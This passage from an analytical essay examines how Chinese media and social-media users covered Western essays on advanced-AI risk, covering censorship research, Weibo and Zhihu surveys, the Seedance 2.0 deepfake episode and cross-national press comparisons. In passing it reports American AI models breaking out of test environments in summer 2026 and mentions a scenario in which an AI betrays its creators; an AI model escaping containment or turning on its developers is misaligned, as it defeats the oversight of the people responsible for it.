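A writer who summarises Amodei's warnings without comment may believe them, doubt them or have no opinion, so the "neutral" label doesn't tell us what the writer thinks. The figure does show that these outlets were not campaigning against the essays, even though all four essays treat China as a competitor or worse. About nine sources did take a position. Duff doesn't report how many of them agreed with the essays, but even if all of them did, they would make up only 15% of the sample.

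Duff read the articles and describes them overall as "sympathetic". The word fits AI Era's summary of "The Adolescence of Technology". Duff calls that summary breathless but also faithful and earnest, and it had kind words for Amodei himself. But "sympathetic" describes how the articles are written, and a writer can take a sympathetic tone without agreeing with the argument. A financial journalist, for example, can explain a central banker's speech carefully and respectfully and still think the bank should do the opposite.

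It can also be hard to decide which articles are neutral. Wall Street News introduced its translation of Amodei's essay with a long summary, which appeared in English as Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026). The summary covers his predictions about jobs, economic growth, biological weapons and concentrated wealth, and even reports his call for controls on chip exports without objecting. It never says that he is right, but it ends by calling the essay a strong wake-up call for the AI investment boom. Careful readers might disagree about whether that is neutral or favourable. Duff doesn't mention having a second person classify the same sources, which is the usual way to measure how often such judgments differ.

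Wallstreetcn's article was neutral, but its introduction made Amodei's forecast sound more alarming than it was. According to the introduction, he warned that AI better than Nobel Prize winners is "highly likely" to arrive within one or two years. In the translation further down the page, he says that it could come that soon but could also take much longer, and that many of his concerns might turn out not to matter.

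Duff's sampling method also affects the result, because the sample includes only sources that discussed one of the four essays. An editor who thought "AI 2027" was nonsense could ignore it, leaving no article to classify. Hostile pieces about AI fears in general, such as Huxiu's attack on the people who supposedly profit from AI anxiety, would also be excluded unless they discussed one of the essays. The 85% therefore describes writers who thought the essays worth covering, and they were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

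Readers seem to have been less neutral than the articles. Duff quotes a Zhihu user who compared humanity to passengers discussing where to eat while the front of their car has already gone over a cliff. Some users in the 2025 thread thought "AI 2027" was propaganda. Nobody has counted which view was more common.

All of this evidence also predates the summer of 2026. Since then, American models have broken out of test environments, and the foreign ministry has publicly rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. An editor who summarised his January essay without comment might feel less free to do the same with his next one, or be more inclined to believe him.

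### What a million readers amounts to

Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) reports the official count for the end of 2025, and People's Daily Online's *9組のデータで見る中国インターネット発展の最新成果* (2026) was still using the same number in November 2026. Set against it, one million views comes to:

1,000,000 ÷ 1,125,000,000 = 0.09%

That is one view for every 1,125 internet users. If every view came from a different person, about nine in every 10,000 users would have seen something about "AI 2027".

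Duff speaks of a readership of a million but doesn't explain how views were converted into readers, so it is safer to treat the figure as views. Each view is unlikely to have come from a different person, since someone interested in the scenario may read AI Era's article, look at the Zhihu thread and come back the next day for new answers. If each person accounts for two views, the total is 500,000 people, or one in 2,250 of China's internet users.

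Many of the 500,000 probably did not read much. Amodei's essay takes well over an hour to read, and even a summary is long for a phone screen. If half stopped after the headline and a few paragraphs, 250,000 read further, or one in 4,500.

The third correction raises the estimate. Other sites copy popular articles, often without showing a view count, and no search finds all the copies. Nobody knows how many people saw AI Era's article on Sina Finance or The Paper. Some people also read the originals, which appear to be freely accessible in mainland China. If the true number of views was ten times as high, which is a very generous assumption, 2.5 million people would have read on, or 0.2% of internet users, under the same assumptions about repeat visits and unfinished articles.

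The factors of two and ten are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. One percent of internet users is 11.25 million people. Under the same assumptions, it would take 45 million views, 45 times the estimate, for that many people to have really read about one of these essays.

Adding up the figures for the four essays wouldn't help much either, because many people surely read more than one. Someone who followed the debate over "AI 2027" would probably also open an article about Amodei nine months later.

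China's billion internet users may be too large a group for comparison, since they include schoolchildren and many pensioners. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) gives a smaller group, for which a million views is about one for every 700 users. Gao (2026) reports in *《数字中国发展报告（2025年）》全文发布* that 74.6% of generative AI users were under 40 at the end of 2025, and that educated people were a core group. There were 602 million users then, so about 450 million were under 40. Even if all million views came from these younger users, more than 99% of them would not have seen the articles.

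The essays could still matter a great deal in smaller circles. China has over 6,600 AI companies, according to People's Daily Online, and a few hundred thousand readers could include a large part of their technical staff. Duff has this audience in mind when suggesting that contributors to AI Era and Synced may influence policymakers and developers. But page views don't distinguish AI engineers from casual readers.

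### Podcasts, magazines and books

There is much less evidence about other long formats. One of the Bilibili videos from April 2025 was an excerpt from an American podcast in which Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander. The uploader added Chinese subtitles to 46 minutes of the three-hour conversation. The parts left out included the discussion of AI that doesn't share human goals. The video had 844 views, 13 likes and no comments.

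Political events seem to reach Chinese media more easily than podcasts do. In April 2026, the American senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on whether AI threatens human existence, with the Chinese academics Xue Lan and Yi Zeng among the speakers. Duff mentions a prominent Chinese commentary on the panel. It appeared on several sites and stressed Sanders's proposal for a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements. The Chinese speakers probably helped by giving editors a domestic reason to cover an American senator.

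Magazines and news sites publish longer pieces about AI risk, such as China Newsweek's feature on the July break-ins, but these often respond to something an American company has done. In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an open letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Two days later, The Paper (2026) ran an interview with an AI ethicist, which Sina also carried. The headline says that technology doesn't simply descend on the world but results from human choices and struggles over values. The Paper's introduction calls Zuckerberg's vision utopian, which is more of a judgment than most articles in Duff's sample contained.

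Outside the mainland, a columnist for Taiwan's Business Weekly wrote about "AI 2027" in April 2025. The column, which the writer linked in a comment under *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage*, presents Kokotajlo as a forecaster with a good record and calls for sustained funding for safety research. The column is in Chinese, but it is evidence about Taiwanese media, which don't work under Beijing's rules.

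In October, the Chinese stock market site CNFOL (2026) introduced a book by the American writer Robert Wright under the title *造神之后* (roughly "After making a god"). The page, which also links to forecasts for the next day's trading, recommends the book to investors as a way to look beyond technical specifications and company valuations.

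## What is left out of Chinese coverage, and who decides?

Chinese articles about Western essays on advanced AI often leave out competition between the United States and China. It is a central theme of all four essays in Duff's study, but only 43% of the 61 Chinese sources (about 26) mentioned it, nearly all of them in passing. Duff thinks individual writers and editors made most of these cuts without instructions from the state. That is probably right, although the evidence is indirect.

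### From a changed word to a missing paragraph

Among sources on "AI 2027", 60% mentioned the competition, compared with 18% of those on "The Adolescence of Technology". There were only a little over 20 articles on each essay, so 18% is about four articles. Differences between the essays probably explain more of the gap than any tightening of control between 2025 and 2026. A summary of "AI 2027" that doesn't mention China leaves out half the plot. Amodei's essay also makes points about jobs and biological weapons, which a writer short of space can cover without mentioning China.

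AI Era left out half the plot of "AI 2027". Its eight-entry timeline goes straight from early 2026, when AI automates programming, to late 2026, when it replaces some jobs. The original has an entry in between, in which China wakes up to advanced AI. Liu Pangpang, a blogger on Tencent News, kept that entry and joked that China had woken up ahead of schedule, but left out the rest of the US-China rivalry.

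Duff found Chinese summaries and translations that softened Amodei's essay in several ways. The account 硅星GenAI summarized his warning as "misuse for seizing power" in general terms, although Amodei had named the Chinese government. A headhunting firm translated "CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) as "large state entities". Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation that kept Amodei's general argument about authoritarian governments misusing AI but omitted the paragraph that singles out the party as a threat. It also reported his call for chip export controls, so its editors were apparently willing to print American plans to hold China back as long as the text didn't call the party a danger.

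Some omissions may have causes other than censorship. The Bilibili excerpt from Dwarkesh Patel's interview stops before the section on the race with China, and *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* treats this as censorship. But the uploader used the first four sections in order and also left out a section on whether superintelligence can transform science, which is hardly sensitive. The uploader may just have stopped because subtitling three hours of conversation is a lot of work.

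Other writers kept China in their accounts. A post on the developer site Juejin called "AI 2027" science fiction, then described the theft of American models and even mentioned Taiwan. The blogger Liu Wei, who may not live in China, called the country "East Big" (东大) and covered a storyline in which Chinese AI betrays its creators. A video on Bilibili included most of the early scenes about China but skipped the scenario's 2030 protests against the Chinese government.

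Any summary leaves things out, so some of the 57% of sources that didn't mention the rivalry may have omitted it for reasons other than caution. A fair test would compare the mainland summaries with summaries of the same essays by writers in Taiwan. If 40% of the Taiwanese summaries also left out the rivalry, caution would explain at most about 17 of the 57 percentage points. A reader who commented on the 2025 study suggested a similar check on Western coverage.

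### Who makes the cuts

Both coverage studies favour self-censorship as the explanation for these omissions, since a writer could lose an account over a sensitive passage. Duff points out that the original essays are freely available in mainland China and that some Chinese sources discuss the passages about China openly. The "AI 2027" website opens without a VPN, even though the scenario includes a coup against the party leadership and a democratic revolution. The government could easily block the site, and presumably would if it wanted to keep the scenario from the public.

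This is good evidence against a general ban, but weaker evidence about articles in Chinese. Officials could tolerate a long English document that few people will finish while telling popular outlets to be careful with it.

The variety of the cuts is probably better evidence that the propaganda authorities did not order them. Such orders would tend to produce similar omissions in many places at once. Instead, one company changed a name, a news outlet removed a paragraph, and Zhihu users argued about all of it in public.

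Editors' rules are harder to exclude as an explanation. Wall Street News may have a standing rule against calling the party a threat, in which case its translator didn't have to decide whether to leave that out. Researchers could look for such rules by comparing articles by different writers at the same outlet. They would need to leave out reprints, such as Sina Finance's and The Paper's reprints of AI Era's timeline, because the editors who reprinted it may not have known that anything was missing.

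Duff also suggests that editors thought their readers were more interested in technology than in geopolitics. That could explain many of the short summaries, but not "large state entities", where the translator kept the passage and only changed who it was about. It also fits poorly with the Zhihu thread on "AI 2027", where China's role was one of the main topics. Many users there complained about it, so an editor might cut such passages simply to avoid irritating readers.

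Interviews with editors, or drafts from before and after editing, would help distinguish these explanations. A leaked instruction would be the clearest evidence of a state order. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) notes that the platforms never disclose how many posts or accounts they censor, so they are little help. Researchers could also post matching summaries of an essay, with and without the paragraph about the party, and see which disappear. If both versions stayed up, that would suggest writers are more cautious than the platforms require.

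### What the censors remove

The political scientists King, Pan and Roberts have used both deletion records and test posts to study censorship of other subjects. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), they asked whether censors mainly remove criticism of the government or posts connected with collective action. By collective action they mean people pursuing a goal together without the government organising it, as in a protest.

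Their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could get to most of them, and returned repeatedly to see which had gone. They followed 85 topics and found 87 sudden bursts of posting. They then identified the event behind each burst and sorted the events by type. Two people who did the sorting independently agreed on 86 of the 87. For each topic, the researchers calculated:

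censorship magnitude = % of posts removed during a burst − % removed at other times

The average was 27 percentage points for events with potential for collective action, −1 for government policies and −4 for other news. Whether a post supported the government made no measurable difference. Censors removed about 80% of both supportive and critical posts about three of the collective action events, including the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei. For three policy topics, among them the one-child policy, they removed about 10% of each. (Pornography and criticism of the censors were exceptions, with high removal rates all the time.)

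One of the most heavily censored events was a non-political one, a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province after the Fukushima nuclear accident. A false rumour had spread there that iodine in salt protects people from radiation. The researchers think censors removed posts about the rush because someone other than the government was getting crowds to act.

The study could not detect posts that websites had blocked before publication. To include these posts, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) ran an experiment, reported in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*. They opened accounts on 100 sites, wrote 1,200 posts and randomly assigned them to accounts. Posts about collective action events were roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be missing than posts about other events, and again it made no clear difference which side they took. Automatic review held back 40% of all the posts, and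 63% of those, or about a quarter of the total, never appeared.

Neither study measured what people chose not to write, which is the main issue with the AI essays. In interviews for the 2014 study, however, website staff were often unsure what the rules were. The researchers suggest that this vagueness may itself be a means of control, because people are more cautious when they don't know exactly what is forbidden. That would help explain why even a headhunting firm edited Amodei so carefully.

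Later work has weakened the claim that criticism doesn't matter to censors. In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) point out that many posts in the 2013 study coincided with official consultations, in which the government had asked for critical comments on its proposals. Censors might well tolerate criticism that the state has requested and still remove other criticism. They argue for a more conservative version of the original finding rather than rejecting it.

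In *Who not what*, Gallagher and Miller (2021) studied which users social media companies report to the government. They found that content mattered less than people commonly think, and that often the important thing was who was posting. If censors think the same way, AI Era takes a greater risk by publishing a paragraph about the party than a blogger with 24 views would.

The data in the two King studies are also more than ten years old. In September 2025, a microphone picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin chatting about organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion of the remark surged on Chinese platforms before the authorities suppressed it, according to Law, and one WeChat user reported that a private joke about immortality never reached his colleague. Nobody was organising a protest, and the 2014 experiment had found that posts criticising top leaders generally stayed up, so either the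 rules have changed or Xi is a special case. Potential for collective action still seems to greatly increase the risk that a post will be removed, but posts can also be removed without it.

### Superintelligence and car crashes

An essay on superintelligence has little potential for collective action because it describes a possible future, and its readers are scattered across the country and have no local official to petition. A fatal crash in a car with automated driving has more potential because there are victims, angry relatives and a manufacturer to blame, and thousands of other people may own the same model.

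In April 2024, an Aito M7 Plus hit a road maintenance vehicle on a highway in Shanxi while its driver-assistance system was operating. A woman who said the crash had killed her husband, brother and son posted videos and pleaded for an investigation. All her posts soon vanished, as did a Chinese business outlet's long investigative article on such systems, according to The Star's *How safe are driverless cars in China?* (2024), reprinted from the New York Times. National state media didn't cover the crash for nine days. They then posted a statement in which Aito denied responsibility, saying its automatic braking worked at up to 85 km/h and the car had been going 114 km/h.

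The collective action explanation fits this case well, since other families and car owners could have joined her campaign. But the public doesn't know who removed the posts. Officials may have ordered it, or the platform may have acted after a complaint from the company. She may also have deleted them herself under pressure, since she told the newspaper she wouldn't discuss the matter further. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) suggests that officials may also be silencing pessimists because they are promoting AI as a source of economic growth.

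Other crashes got much more open coverage. In March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 killed three university students in Anhui, seconds after its driver-assistance system had warned of an obstacle. The Star's *China delays plans for mass production of self-driving cars after accident* (2025) reports that censors had suppressed news of earlier accidents, but news of this one spread quickly. The public discussion led the Ministry of Public Security to warn drivers about the limits of the technology. In July, state television reported that slightly fewer than half of 36 car models tested could safely avoid a crash near a construction site at night. By December, regulators had approved only two of nine carmakers' applications to sell self-driving cars, and only for limited taxi services.

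Semafor's *China dials back robocar ambitions after deadly crash* (2025) says that news of the Xiaomi crash "evaded" the censors, but the censors may have decided to let it spread. Either way, the case doesn't fit the collective action explanation well, because the Xiaomi crash caused more public anger than the crash in Shanxi. In December 2025, Caixin's *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (2025) covered another accident and included an image from an online video of residents and police trying to lift the vehicle off an injured person. ABC News' *A driverless car hits a person crossing against the light in China* reports that when a Baidu robotaxi hit a pedestrian in Wuhan in 2024, most online commenters sided with Baidu because the pedestrian had crossed against the light.

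These individual cases don't show what share of crash posts is deleted, but they make it harder to measure public concern from the posts still online. A researcher might find plenty of calm discussion of superintelligence and few complaints about dangerous cars, and conclude that people in China worry more about the distant risk. Deletions could produce that result even if people worried more about the cars.

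### Can censorship show how seriously Beijing takes advanced AI?

The 2025 study of "AI 2027" coverage proposed using censorship as a source of information about the government. If Beijing came to see artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) as a critical matter of national security, its authors expected three changes:

1. more consistent blocking of foreign AGI forecasts, especially those about competition with China
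2. tighter control of AI discussion inside China, with more uniform opinions
3. official messages about China's AI capabilities and ambitions

In a 2013 talk, King and colleagues showed that the removal rate for posts about Ai Weiwei departed from its earlier trend about five days before his arrest. They found similar shifts before a South China Sea agreement and the demotion of the police chief Wang Lijun. But the researchers already knew what had happened and when, and had enough posts to calculate daily rates. A change in official thinking about AGI would probably be harder to detect this way, because it could take years and Duff found only 61 sources on four essays.

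Duff reported in May 2026 that all four foreign forecasts still appeared to be accessible. Late 2026 is a good time to check whether they have been blocked, because "AI 2027" depicts China starting to take AGI seriously in mid-2026.

General internet controls tightened during 2026, but none of the new campaigns and rules targeted debate about AGI. Duff saw no coherent state-led narrative about AGI in May. Coverage of the American break-ins that summer had common themes, such as how a Chinese model helped, but Chinese outlets still published experts who disagreed about how likely loss of control is.

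Official messages about AI are easy to find. The government's AI+ plan of August 2025 aims for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Xi warned party leaders in early 2026 against letting AI "spiral out of control", and in Shanghai in July he told the world about China's approach to AI. But China has had a national plan for AI since 2017, so such messages would have appeared whatever its leaders thought of AGI. Most are about governing AI and using it in the economy, and they don't announce a race to superintelligence.

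Only the official messages had clearly appeared, and they are the least informative of the three. The absence of blocking doesn't prove much either. The 2025 study suggests it could mean that AGI isn't yet a priority for the leadership, or that censors ignore the essays because so few people read them. A government that took AGI very seriously might also want its engineers to read Amodei. And if an essay were blocked, it might be for insulting the party, even if the government had no view on AGI.

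Suppose the essays had an 80% chance of staying accessible if Beijing did not see AGI as a priority, and a 60% chance if it did. These numbers are invented, but they show how little the evidence can do. Someone who started at 50% and then found the essays accessible should raise the probability that AGI is not a priority to:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) = 57%

A censor who leaves "AI 2027" online may never have heard of it, so what officials write is more direct evidence of their concerns. In the September essay on AI, the minister of state security worried mainly about deepfakes and influence operations, though he may have had other worries he did not mention.

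## What do people say about AI risks on Chinese social media?

When people on Chinese social media discuss AI's effects on society, they write most often about work. They are harshest about misinformation and deepfakes, and they seem to mention extinction and loss of control much less often. The largest counts of posts end in 2024 or early 2025, so they don't cover the American break-ins of summer 2026.

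### WeChat and Zhihu before ChatGPT

Early WeChat articles about AI closely resembled those in the party press. Mao and Shi-Kupfer cite a study of 140,000 articles on AI from 2015 to 2018, drawn from WeChat and People's Daily Online. The researchers used software to group the articles by topic and count positive and negative words. They found the two sources surprisingly similar, having expected WeChat to challenge official views. Companies and government agencies dominated both, and most articles praised AI's economic potential with little criticism. WeChat apparently had some discussion of social and ethical questions, while the software found no prevalent topic of that kind in People's Daily.

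Mao and Shi-Kupfer found much more worry, partly because they searched for "AI ethics" and "AI morality". They left out plain news reports, and for each of the remaining 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu posts, they recorded whether the author stressed risks or benefits, and up to three reasons. On Zhihu, 38.7% of posts stressed risks and 19.4% stressed benefits. On WeChat the figures were 27.1% and 7.1%, and the other authors either weighed both sides or made no overall judgement. Someone who simply enjoys using a chatbot is unlikely to write about "AI morality", so these figures don't contradict the earlier study.

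The concerns differed between the two sites. These are eight of the study's nine categories:

| Concern | WeChat | Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and liability | 18.1% | 4.1% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 2.9% |
| Bias and discrimination | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Concerns for humanity | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Inequality | 8.7% | 9.4% |
| Jobs | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| Human autonomy | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| AI systems nobody can understand | 5.6% | 2.3% |

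Researchers wrote nearly half of the WeChat articles, which probably explains the interest in liability and bias. Zhihu users were more concerned about losing their jobs. "Concerns for humanity" includes the fear that AI will surpass people and threaten them. This fear was especially common on Zhihu before 2018, often with references to films such as *The Matrix*. But the category also includes loneliness and the loss of human warmth in hospitals and schools, so extinction and loss of control accounted for less than the 9% or 10% in the table.

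Some criticism was politically safe. Authors writing about biased algorithms mostly used American examples, such as an Amazon recruiting tool that favoured men. The only Chinese examples of discrimination were commercial platforms that charged some customers more than others. Other authors came closer to criticising public policy. The sociologist Du Junfei complained that older people who couldn't use the pandemic health codes lost access to services, and described a 94-year-old woman whose family had to hold her in an awkward position for a bank's face scan. On Zhihu, users often borrowed from Marx to argue that a few powerful owners would use AI to exploit everyone else. This was probably a fairly safe way to criticise big companies in a country run by a communist party.

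### What Weibo users worry about

The largest recent study, *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026), used 18 search terms to collect 595,403 different Weibo posts from January 2023 to September 1, 2024. The researchers trained a language model to pick out posts about AI's effects on society, then had a DeepSeek model sort those by topic and attitude. This left 152,485 posts, many of them on more than one topic.

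Work, productivity and industrial uses were the most common topic, with 37.3% of the posts. Visions of a future with AI followed with 15.1%, then creative work (14.4%), misinformation and deepfakes (13.4%), regulation (11.9%) and education (11.3%). But posts about work were mostly neutral or informative, and many probably just described a new tool. The topics rank quite differently by attitude, with 83.0% of posts about misinformation and deepfakes negative, compared with 63.8% of those about privacy. Fraud using cloned faces presumably falls mostly under deepfakes.

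Long-term and existential risk had its own category, but it isn't among the six topics that Lai and colleagues single out for their size, so its share was probably below 11.3%. In that category, 62.2% of posts were negative. This figure doesn't show how many people expected a catastrophe, since some may have been worried about more gradual changes. The software's judgement of attitude also differed from a human check in about one post in five.

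AI companions were a smaller but growing topic. The share of posts about emotional interaction with AI rose by about four percentage points over the period, and 27.4% of these posts were positive, one of the highest figures for any topic. However, officials in Shanghai publicly disciplined the companion app Dream Island after its chatbots produced sexualised content harmful to minors, according to *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics. Rules on companion apps followed in 2026.

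The news can change a ranking within days. At the end of August 2024, so many Weibo users posted about deepfakes that Lai and colleagues repeated their analysis without those days to check how much the surge affected the results. They also used a search term for deepfakes, which made posts on that subject easier to find than posts about risks without their own term.

A second Weibo study appears to show more interest in existential risk. *Affective counterpublics under constraint* (Zhang, 2025) examined 20,037 posts from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutions mostly wrote about complying with the rules, while ordinary users responded with satire, outrage and anxiety to misinformation, plagiarism and disputes over who had created a work. Zhang reports that posts with "existential or justice-oriented concerns" got up to 7.3 times as much engagement as posts that followed official policy.

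That category combines two very different things, since a student angry about unfair grades could be making a point about justice. Popular individual accounts also averaged 117.95 likes per post and verified organisations 16.09, which is the same 7.3 ratio. If Zhang's figure comes from this comparison, it may mainly show that Weibo users prefer influencers to government offices, regardless of topic.

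Zhang also describes a campaign against AI cheating whose hashtag drew 2.3 billion views, and says the campaign contributed to national reforms on academic integrity in 2024. That many views would be about two for every internet user in China, so many people must have been counted more than once.

By 2026, jokes about losing one's job to AI were going viral. ChinaTalk describes one example, colleague.skill, a program by the developer Tianyi Zhou that is supposed to "distill" co-workers so that they stay useful to the company after AI has replaced them. Interviewees also told ChinaTalk about bosses who pushed AI too eagerly and about panic among employees. Few people on the Chinese internet seem to object to data centres or the water they use, which is a common complaint in America.

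### Seedance 2.0: pride, unease and a borrowed voice

ByteDance opened its video generator, Seedance 2.0, for testing on Saturday, February 7, 2026. It could turn a written description or pictures into a video of several scenes with sound within a minute. Two days later, Pan Tianhong, who founded the technology outlet MediaStorm and is known online as Tim, posted his test of it on Bilibili. He called the results "terrifying". According to Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*, the model had recreated his office and the back of his body from a single photo, and had given him a voice almost identical to his own.

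In a report by CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel, Pan says he had uploaded only his face and no recording of his voice. By Tuesday, ByteDance had suspended the feature that generated voices from photos of faces (TechNode, *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices*, 2026). The company also stopped users from uploading pictures of real people as references and required them to verify their identity before making videos of themselves.

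Pan has published many videos, and the model may have learned from them which voice belongs to his face. It might not have matched the right voice to a photo of someone with no videos online, so the test doesn't show that it could do this to everyone. Even with that limit, the result would be bad news for actors, teachers who record their lessons and anyone else with hours of video online.

Many people were proud of Seedance. A hashtag about foreigners' high praise for it became a top trend on Chinese social media, The New York Times reported, and shares in short-video companies surged. The film director Jia Zhangke made a short film with the model in which he discusses cinema with an AI version of himself, and wrote that he wasn't worried about technology replacing movies. Other users posted videos of cats fighting Godzilla. By the official launch on Thursday, the topic had more than 70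 million views on Weibo, far more than Duff's estimate of over a million readers for "AI 2027".

Some people were both impressed by Seedance and uneasy about it, so labeling them "optimistic" or "worried" would leave out part of their view. Feng Ji, the producer of the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, called it the strongest video model available but wrote that intellectual property law would face "unprecedented challenges". Tang, a professional maker of AI videos, told Sixth Tone that she could now finish a one-minute video in roughly half a day instead of three or four days. The model helped her short-video account, but she thought it would hurt another account that depended on her technical skills.

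The complaints were mostly about copyright and the use of people's faces. After AI-made fight scenes with the Hong Kong actor Stephen Chow spread online, his agent publicly asked whether the scenes infringed his rights. RADII's *AI Gone Wild* describes similar videos of Jet Li and Jackie Chan, and reports that Disney and Paramount sent ByteDance legal demands within days. The American reaction probably added to the pride in China as well as the worry, since Hollywood's alarm was also a sign that the technology was impressive.

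Sexual deepfakes were a more serious problem. In March, the New York Times reported that a Chinese feminist group had recently drawn attention to tutorials for making them, which circulated openly on Chinese social media. The group said its attempts to report the images had failed, whereas a famous man's video had led to new restrictions within days. However, the group's complaint wasn't specifically about Seedance, and different platforms may have been responsible.

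These complaints about consent, copyright and identity checks all fit a broad definition of AI safety, and some had an effect. But the press coverage doesn't mention anyone asking ByteDance to stop developing more powerful models. Someone could support every restriction the company introduced and still want it to release Seedance 3.0 as soon as possible.

### How anxiety sells courses

Some influencers also profit from fear of AI. An earlier Sixth Tone report describes influencers who sell AI training on Douyin. One of them, Captain Wang, offered a 58-episode course for 999 yuan. It earned 2.5 million yuan in a month, which would mean about 2,500 buyers. He had a little over 230,000 followers, and another influencer in the same business had more than 7 million.

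In *China's Last Bus*, a May 2026 essay in Asterisk, Zilan Qian writes that more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses in 2023 because they were terrified of becoming obsolete. In 2026, thousands of people, including retirees, housewives and office workers, queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones.

Qian explains this through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million people had lost their state-sector jobs, while others were getting rich in the new factories and companies of the south. Many concluded that the change was inevitable and that people who failed to adapt had only themselves to blame. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses an opportunity won't get another. Qian argues that people now feel this way about AI.

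It is hard to test how much of today's rush goes back to the 1990s. Many buyers of AI courses were small children then, and fear of falling behind sells courses in other countries too. But Qian's explanation fits what Mao and Shi-Kupfer found on Zhihu before ChatGPT. Only 14.2% of the posts recommended doing anything about AI's risks, and the most common advice was to improve oneself and adapt. One user suggested learning some programming. On WeChat, though, laws and standards were the most popular remedy.

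This makes anxious posts hard to interpret. A video on Douyin might tell accountants that AI will replace them within two years, then link to a 999-yuan course. A researcher would reasonably classify it as a negative post about job loss. But the seller wants accountants to use more AI, and an accountant who buys the course wants to use more of it too. Lai and colleagues tried to remove only marketing that didn't mention consequences for society, so an advertisement like this could have stayed in their sample.

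The accountant who bought a course may also want the government to slow down automation. People may prepare for a change they don't want if they see no chance of stopping it.

Old North Whale Review's *Why the West Fears AI and China Doesn't*, a blog essay from July 2026, also describes people who build courses for nervous office workers around fear of AI. It adds that Hinton's warnings about existential risk have rarely led to serious conversation in China, among the public or in the industry. The Zhihu threads about Western essays are exceptions. This is one writer's impression, but as a description of most online talk before the summer of 2026, it roughly matches the Weibo data.

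### Who is missing from the posts

Deleted posts are the most obvious gap. King's team saved posts as they appeared, but Lai and colleagues collected theirs retrospectively, so anything removed before then would be missing. This can also distort the ranking of risks. Complaints about deepfakes fit the government's own campaign against AI misuse and are probably fairly likely to stay online, while posts about a self-driving car crash may disappear. Lai's search terms were about generative AI, so they would have missed many of the crash posts anyway.

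Government-hired commentators write some of the posts that remain. Internet users call them the "50 cent party", after a rumour that they get half a yuan per post. Mao and Shi-Kupfer also cite research showing that well-known intellectuals help to guide opinion. Neither group has to label its posts as propaganda, so readers may not be able to tell a paid commentator praising Chinese AI from a proud user of Seedance.

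Automated accounts cause a similar problem. Lai and colleagues removed identical and nearly identical posts, which filters out simple spam but not posts from software that writes something new each time. They also had no stable account numbers, so they could only guess from nicknames which posts came from the same person. Nobody can tell from such data whether 1,000 angry posts came from 1,000 people or from 50.

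The 152,485 posts span 20 months, and even if each had a different author, those people would make up only about one in 7,400 Chinese internet users. Unpopular opinions were also less likely to enter the Zhihu sample, because Mao and Shi-Kupfer took three answers to each question from a site that lists the answers with the most likes or replies first.

The counts also come from mostly text-based sites. They leave out Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app for sharing photos, videos and advice, as well as the videos on Bilibili and Douyin. People who work with their hands may be missing too, at least from the discussion about jobs. ChinaTalk estimates that about 72% of China's workers have jobs that require physical presence, compared with 47% in the United States. A cook or a bricklayer has less reason than a junior accountant to post about chatbots taking over jobs, and may have quite different views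 on whether anyone should slow the chatbots down.

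## How does Chinese coverage of AI risk compare with coverage in other countries?

The few researchers who have compared newspapers directly found that Chinese papers present AI as less threatening than American or British papers do. This evidence is limited, and the largest international studies of AI risks in the news include almost nothing from mainland China. Extinction and loss of control are also minor subjects in the Western press, so the difference in coverage of these risks is probably smaller than Western headlines about China suggest.

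### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing articles from different periods can make countries look different when they aren't. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles from 18 popular American, British and Indian news sites, covering the six months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the six months after. The share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The researchers also read 400 sentences about danger, and AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those from before the release and about two-thirds of those from after. Comparing Chinese articles from early 2022 with American ones from 2023 would therefore make the American press look more worried, even if the press in both countries had changed in the same way. Comparing one country's articles from before the break-ins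 of summer 2026 with another's from after them would cause the same problem.

The kind of outlet matters at least as much. AI Era writes for people who follow AI closely, so its nearest American counterparts are technology newsletters and podcasts, not general newspapers like USA Today. Suppose, using invented figures, that in both countries technology outlets mention loss of control in 30% of their AI articles and general newspapers mention it in 5%. Someone who compared AI Era with USA Today would wrongly conclude that Chinese media mention it six times as often as American media.

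People's Daily is harder to match because no party or government owns a leading national newspaper in the United States. Researchers can instead compare groups of speakers. *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, by Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng, examines how industry, government, academia, media and civil society picture AI in the United States, China and Germany.

The categories also have to keep their meaning in translation. *Anquan* means both safety and security, and *shikong* is an everyday word for a car skidding off the road. A search for *shikong* and "AI" would find Xi's speech in Shanghai, but also reports of accidents in which a driver lost control of a car with an AI assistant. Before counting articles, researchers could have bilingual readers sort the same ones in the original and in translation, and check how often the results match.

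### Chinese and Western newspapers side by side

One direct comparison looked at Chinese and American press reports about a match in March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that comes from China. More than 280 million people in China watched. Researchers found that the Chinese press was more likely than the American press to present AlphaGo as non-threatening. They attributed this to cultural differences and to different understandings of Go in China and the United States.

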